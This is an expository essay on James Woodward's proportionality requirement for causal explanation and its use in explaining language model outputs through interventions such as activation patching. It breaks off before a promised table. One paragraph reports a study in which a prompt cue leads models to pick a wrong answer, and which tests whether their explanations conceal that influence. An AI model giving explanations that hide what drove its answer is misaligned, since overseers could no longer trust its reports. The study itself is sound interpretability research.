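# Woodward's Proportionality Requirement for Causal Explanation, and Its Use in Explaining Language Model Outputs

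## Interventions, variables and the question of grain

In the philosophy of science, proportionality is a standard for judging causal explanations. A causal explanation accounts for an outcome by citing what the outcome depends on, and most outcomes have several true causal explanations, which describe the cause in more or less detail. The philosopher James Woodward holds that these explanations can differ in how well they fit their effect, and that the better one describes the cause in terms that capture what the effect depends on. Stephen Yablo proposed a related idea in 1992 but defined it differently, and Woodward has revised his own wording since 2010.

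A standard of this kind is needed because many of the best explanations leave physics out, even though the world is physical. *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) gives the examples of a criminal's anger, natural selection and rising interest rates. In each case a far more detailed physical explanation presumably exists, which raises the question of why the short one should do as well or better. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a version of the same problem, except that they already have the detailed description.

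### Variables and interventions

Woodward works within interventionism, which explains causation in terms of what would happen if something changed the cause. Interventionists state causal claims in terms of variables, which are properties that can take different values. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward 2003) gives as examples an object's mass, its electric charge and whether it is a raven. The values may be numbers or plain alternatives, but a variable must have at least two, because causal claims are comparisons of what happens under different values.

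Many variables can describe the same object. Colour can be a variable with hundreds of values, one for each shade, or with only two, red and not red. A variable's grain is how finely it divides the possible states of a system, so the variable with hundreds of shades has a finer grain than the one with two values. The explanandum, or effect variable, is the variable whose values someone wants to explain.

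An intervention is a change that sets one variable's value and affects the outcome only through that variable. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two deliberate manipulations that don't qualify. In the first, atmospheric pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the arrival of a storm, but the reading doesn't affect the storm. If an experimenter freely chooses to check the pressure every morning and move the needle to match, the reading still correlates with storms, even though moving the needle doesn't cause them. In the second, patients who receive a drug with no power to heal recover faster because the act of giving it has a placebo effect.

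Woodward's definition excludes both cases. Let I be a candidate intervention on X, with Y as the outcome. There are four conditions:

- I must take over X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it.
- I must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. The placebo case fails here.
- Nothing that causes I may affect Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who copies the pressure fails here.
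- I must leave alone every cause of Y that does not lie on the path from I through X to Y.

These conditions use causal vocabulary, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms. But they do not presuppose whether X affects Y, so an experiment can be used to find out. A natural process that meets the conditions is also an intervention, even without a human experimenter.

Woodward uses the notion of an intervention to state a minimal condition for causation, (M*). X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if some intervention that changed X from $x_1$ to $x_2$ would change Y from $y_1$ to $y_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are different values of X, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are different values of Y.

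(M*) is a weak condition. It is met if changing X from just one value to another changes Y, so a dial with a hundred settings causes a lamp to be on or off even if the lamp switches only between settings 49 and 50. (M*) also sets no minimum size for the change in Y.

### What-if questions

A claim can satisfy (M*) and still explain poorly, so interventionists also need to measure how much it explains. They do this by the range of what-if questions it answers. These are questions about how the effect would have differed if a cause had been different, which Woodward calls "w-questions".

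For Hitchcock and Woodward an explanation has two parts: the values that the cause variables actually had, and a generalisation $Y = g(X_1, \ldots, X_n)$ from which the actual value of Y follows. The generalisation must also give the right value of Y for at least some other values of the causes, when interventions bring those values about. Their example is a plant whose height Y depends on water $X_1$ and fertiliser $X_2$:

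$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U,$$

where U stands for unknown sources of error. Say that $a_1$ is two centimetres per litre. Then three more litres would have made the plant about six centimetres taller. This is no law of nature, and a gardener who drowns the plant will find its limits quickly, but it does tell her something about what the height depends on.

The same test excludes irrelevant factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* cites the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. He would not have become pregnant without the pills either, so they do not explain the outcome.

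On the interventionist view, answering more of these questions makes an explanation deeper because explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on, and each correct answer shows part of that dependence. Galileo's law of free fall, which relates the height of a drop to the time it takes, gives wrong answers for a drop on Mars. Newton's laws give right ones because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables, while Galileo's law treats them as fixed. Hitchcock and Woodward consider Newton's explanation deeper because it covers more possible states of the object being explained, whereas older accounts would credit it with covering more objects. They also allow that a deeper explanation can be less accurate. For example, a rough formula fitted to one field of plants may predict heights there better than a deeper theory of growth does.

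The plant example also illustrates the question of grain. The variable $X_1$ is the total amount of water over the season. If the gardener pours most of it out on the last day, the plant will not grow as tall as it would have with weekly watering, although the total is the same. Hitchcock and Woodward accept that total water is a cause of height but judge it too coarse. They suggest replacing it with a series of variables, one for each week's water, which can be used to answer questions about timing that can't be answered using the total alone.

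### The pigeon and the scarlet target

It would be easy to conclude that finer variables are always better. Yablo's best-known example pulls the other way. A pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red, and at no others. Someone shows it a scarlet target, and it pecks. Consider two claims about why:

- The target's being scarlet caused the pigeon to peck.
- The target's being red caused the pigeon to peck.

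To apply (M*), we use the variables RED (red or not red) and SCARLET (scarlet or not scarlet), with PECK (peck or no peck) as the explanandum.

| Target | RED | SCARLET | PECK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | red | scarlet | peck |
| Maroon | red | not scarlet | peck |
| Blue | not red | not scarlet | no peck |

An intervention that swaps the scarlet target for a blue one changes RED from red to not red and SCARLET from scarlet to not scarlet, and the pecking stops. By (M*), then, RED causes PECK, and so does SCARLET.

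Most people nonetheless find the claim about red more informative because of the maroon target. Someone who knows only that SCARLET makes a difference to PECK cannot tell what the pigeon would do with a target that is not scarlet, since it pecks at some of these and ignores others. Knowing how PECK depends on RED is enough to predict its response to every target in the table.

Woodward mostly keeps (M*) as the test of whether a causal claim is true, and looks for a separate standard to rank the claims that pass. He also considers a stricter version, on which *every* intervention that changes X from $x_1$ to $x_2$ must change Y from $y_1$ to $y_2$. This would make the claim about SCARLET false, because a change from scarlet to not scarlet could be a change to maroon. One reason he mostly keeps (M*) is that the stricter condition rejects many causal claims that people ordinarily accept. Another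 is that it still requires only one suitable pair of values, so a variable with many values can satisfy it while the claim leaves most what-if questions unanswered.

That standard has to apply to the choice of variables, since RED and SCARLET describe the same target and the same bird. *The Problem of Variable Choice* (Woodward 2015) treats the issue as a general one, since many methods of causal inference reach different conclusions about a system's causal relationships depending on which variables a researcher uses.

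### From tokens to logits

A large language model is a neural network that computes which token is likely to come next in a given text. Tokens are words or parts of words. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of "camembert", which a model might split into "cam", "emb" and "ert".

The network starts by assigning each token a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. Much of this computation is self-attention, in which the new list at one token's position depends on the lists at other positions. The network computes three further lists for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one token's query with another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a single number. It scales and normalises these numbers,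 then uses them as weights in a sum of the tokens' value lists. Any number or list of numbers that the network computes along the way is called an activation.

From the final list at the last position the network computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token i, then its probability is

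$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If a model had a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Explaining a token's logit is therefore a different task from explaining its probability.

Activations and logits are variables in Woodward's sense, and researchers can intervene on them. One way is ablation, or disabling part of the network and watching what changes. Another is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines it as fixing certain variables to the values they would have on a different input. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and records some of its activations.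 She then runs it on "The capital of France is" and, partway through, replaces the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. If the logit for "Rome" rises, the activations she replaced make a difference to it.

This procedure meets the conditions on interventions more cleanly than most experiments do. The recorded numbers override whatever the earlier layers would have produced there, and the rest of the network computes by the same rules as before, so any change in the logits comes through the replaced activations. Geiger and colleagues stress how unusual this is, since nobody can measure and manipulate the small parts of a brain or an economy so precisely.

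Intervening also guards against mistaking a correlation for causation, as someone would if they thought a falling barometer caused a storm. A popular alternative, probing, uses a separate classifier to predict some feature of the input from the activations. Millière and Buckner compare a successful probe to an apparatus that recovers a word from the ripples after someone has thrown its letters into a pond. The ripples carry information about the word, but it does not follow that the pond uses that information.

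### Too many true causes

Interventions can thus establish that an activation affects a logit, and they can do so for a great many activations. Counting only one list of 768 numbers per layer, a small model with 12 layers produces 9,216 numbers at the last position alone. Changing almost any of them will shift some logit, if only in the third decimal place, which is enough to satisfy (M*). Groups of activations can also be variables, as can coarser summaries, such as whether a certain sum is above or below zero. There are therefore more true causal claims than a person could read.

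One response is to report everything. *Causal Abstraction* grants that in an obvious sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, since they have its weights and can compute every step. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls the full record of a network's computation on an input a "straightforward explanation" and accepts it as a valid causal explanation, though it may not be a good one. Millière and Buckner think a complete mathematical description of a language model would, on its own, be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

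Part of this complaint is that readers cannot follow billions of multiplications. But difficulty may not be the only problem. In the pigeon example, the word "scarlet" is easy to understand, yet the claim about scarlet is still the weaker explanation.

The problem also arises in experiments on individual parts of a network. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) concerns models that answer a multiple-choice question and then explain their answer. The prompt contains a cue that names a wrong option, which usually leads the model to choose that option. The experiments test whether the cue's identity also influences the explanation. Finding that an intervention on some site in the network changes the explanation is weak evidence of this, because the same would be true of any site that matters for producing fluent text, whether or not it carries information about the cue. The proposed test is therefore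 narrower. Replacing the representation of one cue with that of another must move the explanation towards the new cue, and must do so by more than a matched intervention that carries no cue identity. The values of the cause variable must be the options the cue can name, because a variable for whether a cue is present would not distinguish one cue from another.

A search for the right variables may not end in a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) urges researchers to reflect on what role uniqueness should play in the search for explanations of this kind, and recommends exploring stricter criteria and stating the practical goals of an explanation openly.

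The variables that could explain the logit of "Rome" might include a single number in the seventh layer, the whole list of 768 numbers at the last position, and a coarse variable for the country the prompt names. Each could pass (M*), so (M*) alone may not settle which variables an explanation should name.

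## Woodward's requirement and how it changed

Woodward ranks the claims that satisfy (M*) by how well their variables fit the effect. His 2010, 2018 and 2021 versions of this requirement are not all equivalent. Under the 2010 version, needless detail in the description of a cause is a fault. Two counterexamples persuaded him to drop this condition from the later versions.

### The 2010 condition

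Franklin-Hall quotes the 2010 version, which Woodward labels (P), in full. The effect must depend systematically on the cause, in the interventionist sense, and this dependence should at least approximate an ideal with two clauses:

- (a) The claim conveys accurate information, explicitly or implicitly, about the conditions under which alternative states of the effect occur.
- (b) The claim conveys only such information, so a change from one state of the cause to another always goes with a change in the effect.

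Clause (a) rules out omission, which means failing to represent a dependence that exists. Clause (b) rules out redundancy, where a cause variable distinguishes between states that have the same effect.

We can think of the dependence as a function that maps each value of the cause variable to the resulting value of the effect. Clause (b) requires this function to be one-to-one, meaning that different values of the cause always lead to different values of the effect. Franklin-Hall sums up (P) as a demand for a one-to-one relationship between the two sets of values, and Kinney and Lombrozo read it the same way in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* (2021). RED meets this demand in the pigeon's case, since red leads to pecking and not red leads to not pecking.

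*Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the philosophical literature, divides the same idea into three virtues. A claim is exhaustive to the extent that it covers the relevant possibilities, accurate to the extent that it is right about the possibilities it covers, and parsimonious to the extent that its function is one-to-one. The survey's example is a platform that collapses under any weight above 1,000 kilograms. Here are four variables for the load:

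- *Above 1,000 kg or not.* This has all three virtues.
- *1,600 kg or 800 kg.* This is not exhaustive, because it has no value for a load of 1,200 kg.
- *1,600 kg or not.* This is exhaustive but inaccurate, because the platform also collapses under 1,200 kg.
- *The exact weight,* together with a function that gives "collapse" for every weight above 1,000 kg. This is exhaustive and accurate but not parsimonious, because thousands of different weights lead to the same result.

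Parsimony corresponds to clause (b), and exhaustivity and accuracy together cover clause (a). The match is imperfect, because the claim about "1,600 kg or not" passes (M*), so Woodward would call it true but incomplete rather than false. The survey allows for this in a footnote. Whether the defect is an inaccuracy or an omission depends on whether we take the claim to be about every way of not weighing 1,600 kg or only some.

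### Two counterexamples

It is also unclear whether clause (a) requires exhaustivity, and this ambiguity proved important. Discussions of the pigeon usually compare RED with SCARLET, but Franklin-Hall considers this comparison too easy. She replaces SCARLET with a variable, V, whose only values are scarlet and cyan.

The pigeon pecks at scarlet targets and ignores cyan ones, so V passes (M*). V also satisfies (P) just as well as RED does, because the information about these two colours is accurate and each goes with a different response. But someone who knows only how pecking depends on V cannot tell what the pigeon would do with a maroon or blue target.

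Her recipe works for almost any event, since it requires only that the event depend on something an intervention could change. One value of the variable is the most detailed description of what actually happened, and the other is an equally detailed state of affairs in which the event would not have occurred. Suppose that a car takes a bend at 50 miles per hour and crashes, and that it would have crashed at any speed above 30. A variable with the values 50 and 20 satisfies (P) as well as a variable for whether the speed exceeds 30. So (P) gives no reason to prefer the coarser description, although its supporters wanted it to provide one.

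Franklin-Hall suggests that they had exhaustivity in mind without stating it, and she calls (P) plus exhaustivity the "spirit" of the requirement. She goes on to argue that the spirit fails too, because it favours causes that lump together every possible way of producing the effect. She also suggests why the problem escaped notice. The fine-grained variables that people usually think of have many values, perhaps one for each shade, so they fail clause (b) whenever the effect has only two values. Clause (b), the ban on redundancy, therefore seemed to give coarse variables their advantage.

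The other counterexample shows that clause (b) is a mistake. It comes from Shapiro and Sober's *Against Proportionality* (2012), and Woodward retells it in a blog post, *Proportionality* (2021). Suppose a function F takes a quantity X to a quantity Y, that both X = 3 and X = 22 give Y = 6, and that X is in fact 3. Shapiro and Sober were attacking the idea that a proportional cause contains no more than is necessary for the effect. X = 3 contains more than is necessary for Y = 6, because X = 22 would have given the same result. If a causal claim had to be proportional to be true, it would be false that X = 3 caused Y = 6, which is hard to believe.

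Physics has many functions of this shape. If we ignore air resistance, a cannon at an angle of 30 degrees throws its ball as far as the same cannon at 60 degrees. The law relating angle to distance is a sound causal law and explains well where the ball lands, but it fails clause (b). To satisfy the clause, we would have to replace the angle with a variable that has the same value at 30 and 60 degrees.

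Woodward conceded the point. He never made proportionality a condition of truth, so he could have replied that the claim about X = 3 is true but ranks low. He conceded because ranking it low would also be a mistake, since people don't consider a causal law worse just because two of the causes it covers happen to have the same effect.

The counterexamples show opposite problems with (P). V satisfies (P) even though it leaves out most of what pecking depends on, while the claim about F fails (P) even though it leaves out nothing. Adding exhaustivity to (P) would rule out V, but the claim about F would still fail.

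### (P*) and the 2021 version

In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) starts again from the ways a causal explanation can go wrong. He lists falsity, which is claiming a dependence that does not exist, and omission, which is failing to represent one that does, but he does not list redundancy.

The paper appeared online in 2018 and in print in 2021. It replaces (P) with (P*), which applies when several causal claims about the same explanandum E use different variables and all pass (M*) or a similar minimal test. Other things being equal, we should then prefer the claims that "more fully represent or exhibit" the patterns of dependence that hold for E.

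The 2021 version is in chapter 8 of Woodward's book *Causation with a Human Face*. Hitchcock quotes its central part in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* (2021). Given several candidate cause variables for E, one variable satisfies proportionality better than another to the extent that the dependence claims it appears in avoid falsity and omission. These two faults motivated the requirement in 2018, and in 2021 they became part of its definition. Kinney and Lombrozo quote a further passage in which Woodward says that representing more of the dependence improves proportionality only until the claim covers all the possible values of E.

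Woodward says the distinctive contribution of proportionality is to rule out omission. The ordinary interventionist conditions on causation already exclude the other fault, which is claiming dependences that don't exist. His example of this fault in *Proportionality* is the claim that the pigeon pecked because the target was some colour or other. This is too general, since the pigeon does not peck at targets of every colour.

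### A badly chosen variable and a missing arrow

An explanation can omit a dependence, or include a false one, even when its variables are well chosen. Suppose that smoking causes both lung cancer and yellow fingers, and that neither of these causes the other. A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, should then have an arrow from smoking to each of them. A graph with only the arrow to yellow fingers omits a real dependence. Smoking is still a good variable, but the graph lacks a variable for lung cancer and an arrow leading to it. A graph with an arrow from yellow fingers to lung cancer uses good variables but wrongly represents one as a cause of the other.

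A graph with an arrow from SCARLET to PECK has the arrow in the right place, but the variable SCARLET divides up the colours badly. Woodward reserves the word "proportionality" for problems with the choice of variable. He admits that the boundary between these problems and missing arrows is somewhat arbitrary, because in both cases the explanation fails to represent a dependence that exists.

The boundary is still useful, because the repairs differ. One can repair SCARLET by regrouping the target's possible colours, but regrouping the ways people smoke cannot add lung cancer to a graph that omits it. Franklin-Hall distinguishes the cases by testing whether the variables are distinct, meaning that every combination of their values is logically and metaphysically possible. A driver can be angry or serene on either a wet or a dry road, so the driver's mood and the state of the road are distinct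 variables. An explanation of a crash that cites only the wet road may therefore lack an arrow from the driver's mood. SCARLET and RED are not distinct, because no target can be scarlet without being red. They describe the same feature of the target at different grains, and proportionality applies to the choice between them.

### How to apply the requirement

(P*) is a rule for comparing claims. The claim that V causes PECK conveys everything about how pecking depends on V, so its fault is visible only when V is compared with RED, which can be used to state dependences that V misses. Applying (P*) therefore identifies only the best of the candidates that people have thought of. If researchers have come up with only SCARLET and V, applying (P*) will not lead them to RED.

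Proportionality, unlike truth, is also a matter of degree, because a claim can omit a little or a lot. For this reason Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, the chapter with the latest version of the requirement, denies that a causal claim must be proportional to be true. He treats greater proportionality as a reason to prefer a claim, but one that other considerations can outweigh. In his blog post, he recommends that psychologists ask people to rate how strong a causal relationship is, since a yes-or-no question would miss differences of degree. He knew of only one set of relevant experiments, by Lien and Cheng in 2000, which found that considerations like proportionality strongly influence people's judgments. As far as he knew, nobody had asked people to compare the claims about red and scarlet.

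The comparison makes sense only for a fixed explanandum. PECK has two values, and RED is enough to account for both. Suppose the pigeon pecks harder at scarlet targets than at maroon ones, and we want to explain how hard it pecks. RED would then omit a dependence, and a variable that distinguishes shades of red would do better. If people could adjust the explanandum after seeing the candidates, they could make almost any variable come out best. Woodward grants that investigators choose an explanandum because it interests them, and he thinks every theory of explanation has to allow for this. But once they have chosen, what the effect depends on is a matter of fact. Kinney and Lombrozo quote him as denying that proportionality varies with the idiosyncrasies of particular people's interests.

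The last restriction is that (P*) applies only to explanations that someone can actually exhibit, by setting out the dependence so that others can see it. "Red targets cause the pigeon to peck" is enough, because people readily take it to mean that pecking depends on whether the target is red. In physics, exhibiting an explanation usually means writing down equations and solving them. It is not enough to say that a derivation exists in principle. Even if the movements of the stock market follow from fundamental physics, an economist who pointed this out would not have explained them.

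Woodward's best illustration is a remark by Richard Feynman in the mid-1950s. Feynman said he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, even though he had helped create the theory of how electrons behave. If superconductivity follows from that theory, an explanation already existed "in principle", but Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for actually supplying one.

This restriction matters a lot because, once redundancy is no longer a fault, proportionality would never favor a coarser description over a complete description in terms of fundamental physics with all its consequences worked out. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, the companion to the survey, reports Woodward's answer that in practice nobody ever has such an explanation.

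Woodward accepts part of the objection that this makes the requirement depend on human limitations. He agrees that they affect which explanations are available for comparison, but holds that they do not determine how the available ones compare. He adds that whether someone has produced a derivation is an objective matter, just as it is for a proof that someone may have produced or merely claimed to exist. He also allows that people might produce a derivation that no human can follow. This possibility matters for neural networks because researchers already have the full record of a network's computation, which makes the most detailed explanation available for comparison.

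### Why the function must be onto but need not be one-to-one

A function from cause to effect is onto if every value of the effect follows from at least one value of the cause. Woodward notes that a claim about a deterministic relationship can satisfy (P*) only if its function is onto.

To see why, imagine a pigeon that pecks many times at red targets, once at orange targets and never at anything else. The explanandum is the number of pecks, with the values none, one and many. A variable with the values red and blue satisfies (M*), since changing the target from red to blue changes the number of pecks from many to none. But neither value leads to exactly one peck, so a claim that uses this variable omits part of the dependence, namely that the pigeon pecks once at orange targets.

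Being onto is not sufficient. V is onto for PECK, because scarlet leads to pecking and cyan to not pecking, but it leaves out all the other colours.

A function that is not one-to-one has no comparable defect, because it contains the information that two values of the cause lead to the same value of the effect. A gunner who knows how distance depends on angle can see that 30 and 60 degrees give the same distance. She may not need both angles, but her knowledge of what the distance depends on is complete and correct. The same goes for Shapiro and Sober's F, which fully satisfies (P*).

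If the function from cause to effect is one-to-one and onto, and the variables have finitely many values, then both variables have the same number of values. PECK has two values, so a cause variable that met the 2010 ideal for it could have only two. Under (P*), the cause variable must have at least two values, but it can have any number above that.

### Ten colours

A small example makes it possible to score the variables. Suppose that targets come in ten colours, that four of these are shades of red, and that the pigeon pecks at the four and at no others. The actual target was scarlet. For each colour there is a question about what the pigeon would do if someone set the target to that colour. Four claims compete to answer these ten questions:

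- SCARLET causes PECK. A scarlet target leads to pecking, and some change to a target that is not scarlet would stop it.
- V causes PECK. A scarlet target leads to pecking, and a cyan target does not.
- RED causes PECK. A red target leads to pecking, and a target that is not red does not.
- COLOUR causes PECK. COLOUR has ten values, one for each colour, and comes with a function $f$. This function takes scarlet, crimson, maroon and cardinal to "peck" and takes the other six colours to "no peck".

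The table shows the answer that each claim supports. A dash means that the claim does not settle the question.

| Target | SCARLET | V | RED | COLOUR with $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | peck | peck | peck | peck |
| Crimson | – | – | peck | peck |
| Maroon | – | – | peck | peck |
| Cardinal | – | – | peck | peck |
| Cyan | – | no peck | no peck | no peck |
| Blue | – | – | no peck | no peck |
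| Green | – | – | no peck | no peck |
| Yellow | – | – | no peck | no peck |
| Purple | – | – | no peck | no peck |
| Grey | – | – | no peck | no peck |
| **Questions answered** | **1** | **2** | **10** | **10** |

SCARLET does worst, because its second value covers nine colours and the pigeon does not respond to them all in the same way. Someone who knows only the claim about SCARLET knows that at least one of the nine would stop the pecking, but not which. Under the stricter alternative to (M*), all nine would have to stop it. The claim would then imply an answer to all ten questions, but it would be false rather than incomplete, because it would imply the wrong answers for crimson, maroon and cardinal.

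V can be used to answer one more question than SCARLET, even though Franklin-Hall designed V to be a bad variable. V determines the outcome in both of the cases it covers but does not cover the other eight. Woodward does not rank V against SCARLET, and his argument requires only that both fall well short of RED.

RED and COLOUR tie under (P*). They would not have tied under the 2010 version, because COLOUR separates crimson from maroon and blue from green, and these distinctions make no difference to the pecking. Under (P*) the distinctions do not make COLOUR less proportional, because $f$ specifies which colours lead to pecking. At most, Woodward objects that COLOUR is a less economical way of conveying the same dependence. Kinney and Lombrozo reach the same result with a light bulb. A dial with ten positions, five of which turn the bulb on, is as proportional a cause of the light as a simple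 switch.

We can get ten answers from COLOUR only by using the function $f$. Without it, someone would know little more than that the target was scarlet and that its colour made some difference. This is why Hitchcock points out that the 2021 version assesses a variable together with the claims about dependence in which it figures. The variable's value records what happened, and the function records how the effect depends on the variable. An exact value such as "scarlet" seems too specific only if it has to record both. Hitchcock's example is a picture too heavy for its hook, and in reply Woodward agreed that an exact value with a suitable function captures the dependence equally well.

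### Which questions count

The scores depend on the list of questions, and a more sophisticated measure does not remove this dependence. Kinney and Lombrozo discuss a proposal by Pocheville and colleagues from 2017, intended for cases where the cause only makes the effect more or less probable. It uses mutual information, the average amount of information that interventions on the cause C give about the effect E. In its usual form this is

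$$I(C;E) = \sum_{c,e} p(do(c))\, p(e \mid do(c)) \log_2 \frac{p(e \mid do(c))}{p(e)},$$

where $do(c)$ is an intervention that sets C to the value c, and $p(e)$ is the overall probability of e across all the interventions.

Suppose an experimenter picks one of the ten colours at random, with equal chances. COLOUR and RED then each give 0.97 bits of information about whether the pigeon pecks, which is the maximum possible with this setup. SCARLET gives only 0.14 bits. These scores agree with the table, but we cannot calculate V's score in the same way because V has no value for eight of the ten colours. If the experimenter picks only between scarlet and cyan, with equal chances, V gives one bit, which is more than RED gave. A score that covers only the cases where a variable has a value cannot show what the variable leaves out, so we have to fix the range of possibilities beforehand and use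 the same range for every candidate.

It is difficult to say in general what makes a possibility relevant. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* points out that a bomb weighing one kilogram would also bring down the platform. We don't count this as a counterexample to the claim that the platform collapses only under weights above 1,000 kg, because we treat the bomb as irrelevant. For Woodward, the choice of explanandum and the empirical facts together determine how much variation an explanation must account for. In the table, we stipulated that there were ten colours.

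### Permission to leave detail out

The drawback of the tie between RED and COLOUR is that, according to the survey, there seems to be no reason to prefer general causes once parsimony is dropped, because a cause of any degree of detail can figure in an accurate and exhaustive claim. Woodward accepts this, and in his later work proportionality permits the use of a coarser variable but does not require it.

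*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* takes the other course and keeps a preference for coarse variables. It builds on causal feature learning, a method from machine learning for constructing a coarse variable out of a fine one. The method puts two fine-grained states $x_1$ and $x_2$ into the same group exactly when intervening to produce either of them gives the same probabilities for the effect:

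$$x_1 \sim x_2 \iff p(Y = y \mid do(x_1)) = p(Y = y \mid do(x_2)) \text{ for every value } y \text{ of } Y.$$

In the example, the fine-grained states are the ten colours and Y is PECK. The four shades of red form one group because each leads to pecking with probability 1, and the other six colours form another because each leads to it with probability 0. These two groups are the values of RED. On this account, the best variable is the coarsest one whose values each have a single, determinate effect, which breaks the tie in RED's favour. The account also gives a different reason for rejecting V. The claim about RED implies that the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, but the claim about V does not imply the claim about RED.

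Woodward could accept this way of constructing RED without agreeing that RED should be preferred. The construction shows why we can safely use RED here, since once we know whether the target is red, its exact shade makes no further difference to whether the pigeon pecks.

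## When finer detail makes no further difference

Woodward calls this relation between RED and the exact colour conditional irrelevance, or sometimes conditional independence. It involves fine variables, coarse variables and an effect E. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, counts the fine variables as irrelevant to E, given the coarse ones, when three conditions hold:

- Some interventions on the coarse variables change E.
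- Some interventions on the fine variables change E.
- While interventions hold the coarse variables fixed, no intervention that changes the fine variables consistently with those fixed values changes E.

COLOUR is irrelevant to PECK, given RED. Both variables matter on their own, since changing RED from red to not red stops the pecking, and so does changing COLOUR from scarlet to blue. But if RED is held at red, the only possible colours are scarlet, crimson, maroon and cardinal, and the pigeon pecks at all four; if RED is held at not red, it pecks at none of the other six. COLOUR is still relevant given SCARLET, because with SCARLET held at not scarlet, changing the colour from crimson to blue stops the pecking.

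The condition that the fine variables matter on their own excludes trivial cases such as the day of the week, which makes no difference to the pigeon even before any coarse variable is taken into account. Woodward is interested in detail that does matter, but whose whole influence a few coarser variables capture. One of his examples is the nuclear forces. If these were different enough, there would be no stable atoms and no chemistry. But for most chemical purposes, a few numbers, such as the mass and charge of the nucleus, summarise everything relevant about these forces, so a chemist who has those numbers can ignore what goes on inside the nucleus.

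### Interventions rather than correlations

The term "conditional independence" comes from probability theory, where one variable "screens off" another if the second gives no further information once we know the first. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, restates Woodward's idea in this form. Let b be a detailed fact, B the coarser fact that b guarantees, and A the effect. Then b is relevant on its own if it raises the probability of A, and irrelevant given B if

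$$\Pr(A \mid B \text{ and } b) = \Pr(A \mid B).$$

In her example of a kettle, how the water molecules move makes a difference to whether the water boils. But once we know that the water is at 100 degrees under normal conditions, how each molecule moves makes no further difference.

Woodward's own definition concerns what would happen under interventions, which correlations in data don't always reveal. Suppose that every target the pigeon has seen was either scarlet or blue. In the records, "not scarlet" always means blue, so SCARLET screens off COLOUR. But if an experimenter replaces a blue target with a maroon one, SCARLET stays the same and the pigeon starts pecking, so the exact colour still matters.

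The data can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a trainer tends to blindfold the pigeon on days when the target is maroon, then among red targets, maroon will be correlated with less pecking. The shade then gives information about the pecking even when we know the target is red. But an intervention on the shade wouldn't affect whether the pigeon is blindfolded, so it would make no difference to the pecking. Robertson requires her probabilities to be objective rather than personal degrees of belief, but this helps only if they also reflect what interventions would do.

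Conditional irrelevance is also stronger than multiple realizability, which philosophers often cite to show that psychology is independent of physics. A coarse state is multiply realizable if different fine states can realize it, as when differently built brains can be in the same mental state. Conditional irrelevance requires every fine state that realizes a given coarse state to have the same effect. "Not scarlet" is multiply realizable because nine colours realize it, but those colours do not all have the same effect on the pigeon.

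A theory can meet this standard even if it follows completely from a finer one. Woodward points out that a psychological theory derived from a true neurobiological theory would adequately explain the phenomena it covers without the neurobiology. Whether finer detail is irrelevant is therefore a different question from whether one theory reduces to another.

### The simple form

For a deterministic system in fixed background circumstances, the third condition reduces to a statement about two functions, f and p. Let y be a complete fine-grained state of the system, such as the target's exact colour. Let f(y) be the effect that follows when an intervention puts the system in state y, and let p(y) be the coarse variable's value in that state. We say p merges two states if it gives them the same value.

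Holding the coarse variable fixed while changing the fine state means moving between states that p merges. The effect never changes under such a move exactly when, for all states $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$\text{if } p(y_1) = p(y_2), \text{ then } f(y_1) = f(y_2).$$

In other words, f is constant on every set of states that p merges. If so, we can define a function g on the values of the coarse variable. For a value x, we pick any state y with p(y) = x and let g(x) be f(y). It doesn't matter which state we pick, because they all have the same effect. It follows that

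$$f(y) = g(p(y)) \text{ for every } y,$$

so the effect depends on the fine state only through the coarse variable. The reasoning also runs backwards. If there is a g that satisfies this equation, then two states with the same value of p must have the same effect. The other two conditions in Woodward's definition now amount to one, since f takes more than one value if and only if g does.

The cannon from the discussion of Shapiro and Sober makes a good example. Suppose that without air resistance its greatest range is 1,000 metres. At an angle of y degrees, the ball then lands at a distance of

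$$f(y) = 1000 \sin 2y.$$

Let the coarse variable x be the number of degrees between the angle y and 45 degrees, so that $x = p(y) = |y - 45|$. The distance in metres is then $g(x) = 1000 \cos 2x$. Angles of 30 and 60 degrees both give x = 15, and both send the ball 866 metres. Given x, the exact angle is therefore irrelevant to the distance. A variable for whether the barrel points above 45 degrees is too coarse, because it groups 50 degrees, which gives 985 metres, with 80 degrees, which gives 342.

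The derivation assumes that p has a value for every state. Without this assumption, Franklin-Hall's V would pass the test trivially, since it merges no colours.

### Omission and redundancy

The two functions also make it easy to state the faults that the 2010 version of proportionality was meant to exclude. A variable omits a dependence if it merges two states with different effects, and it is redundant if it separates two states with the same effect.

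Ten colours make 45 pairs. The pigeon pecks at one colour and not the other in 24 pairs, and treats both alike in the other 21. For each of four variables, the table counts the pairs where the variable's value is the same but the pigeon's response differs, and the pairs where the value differs but the response is the same. WARM has one value for yellow and the four reds, and another for everything else.

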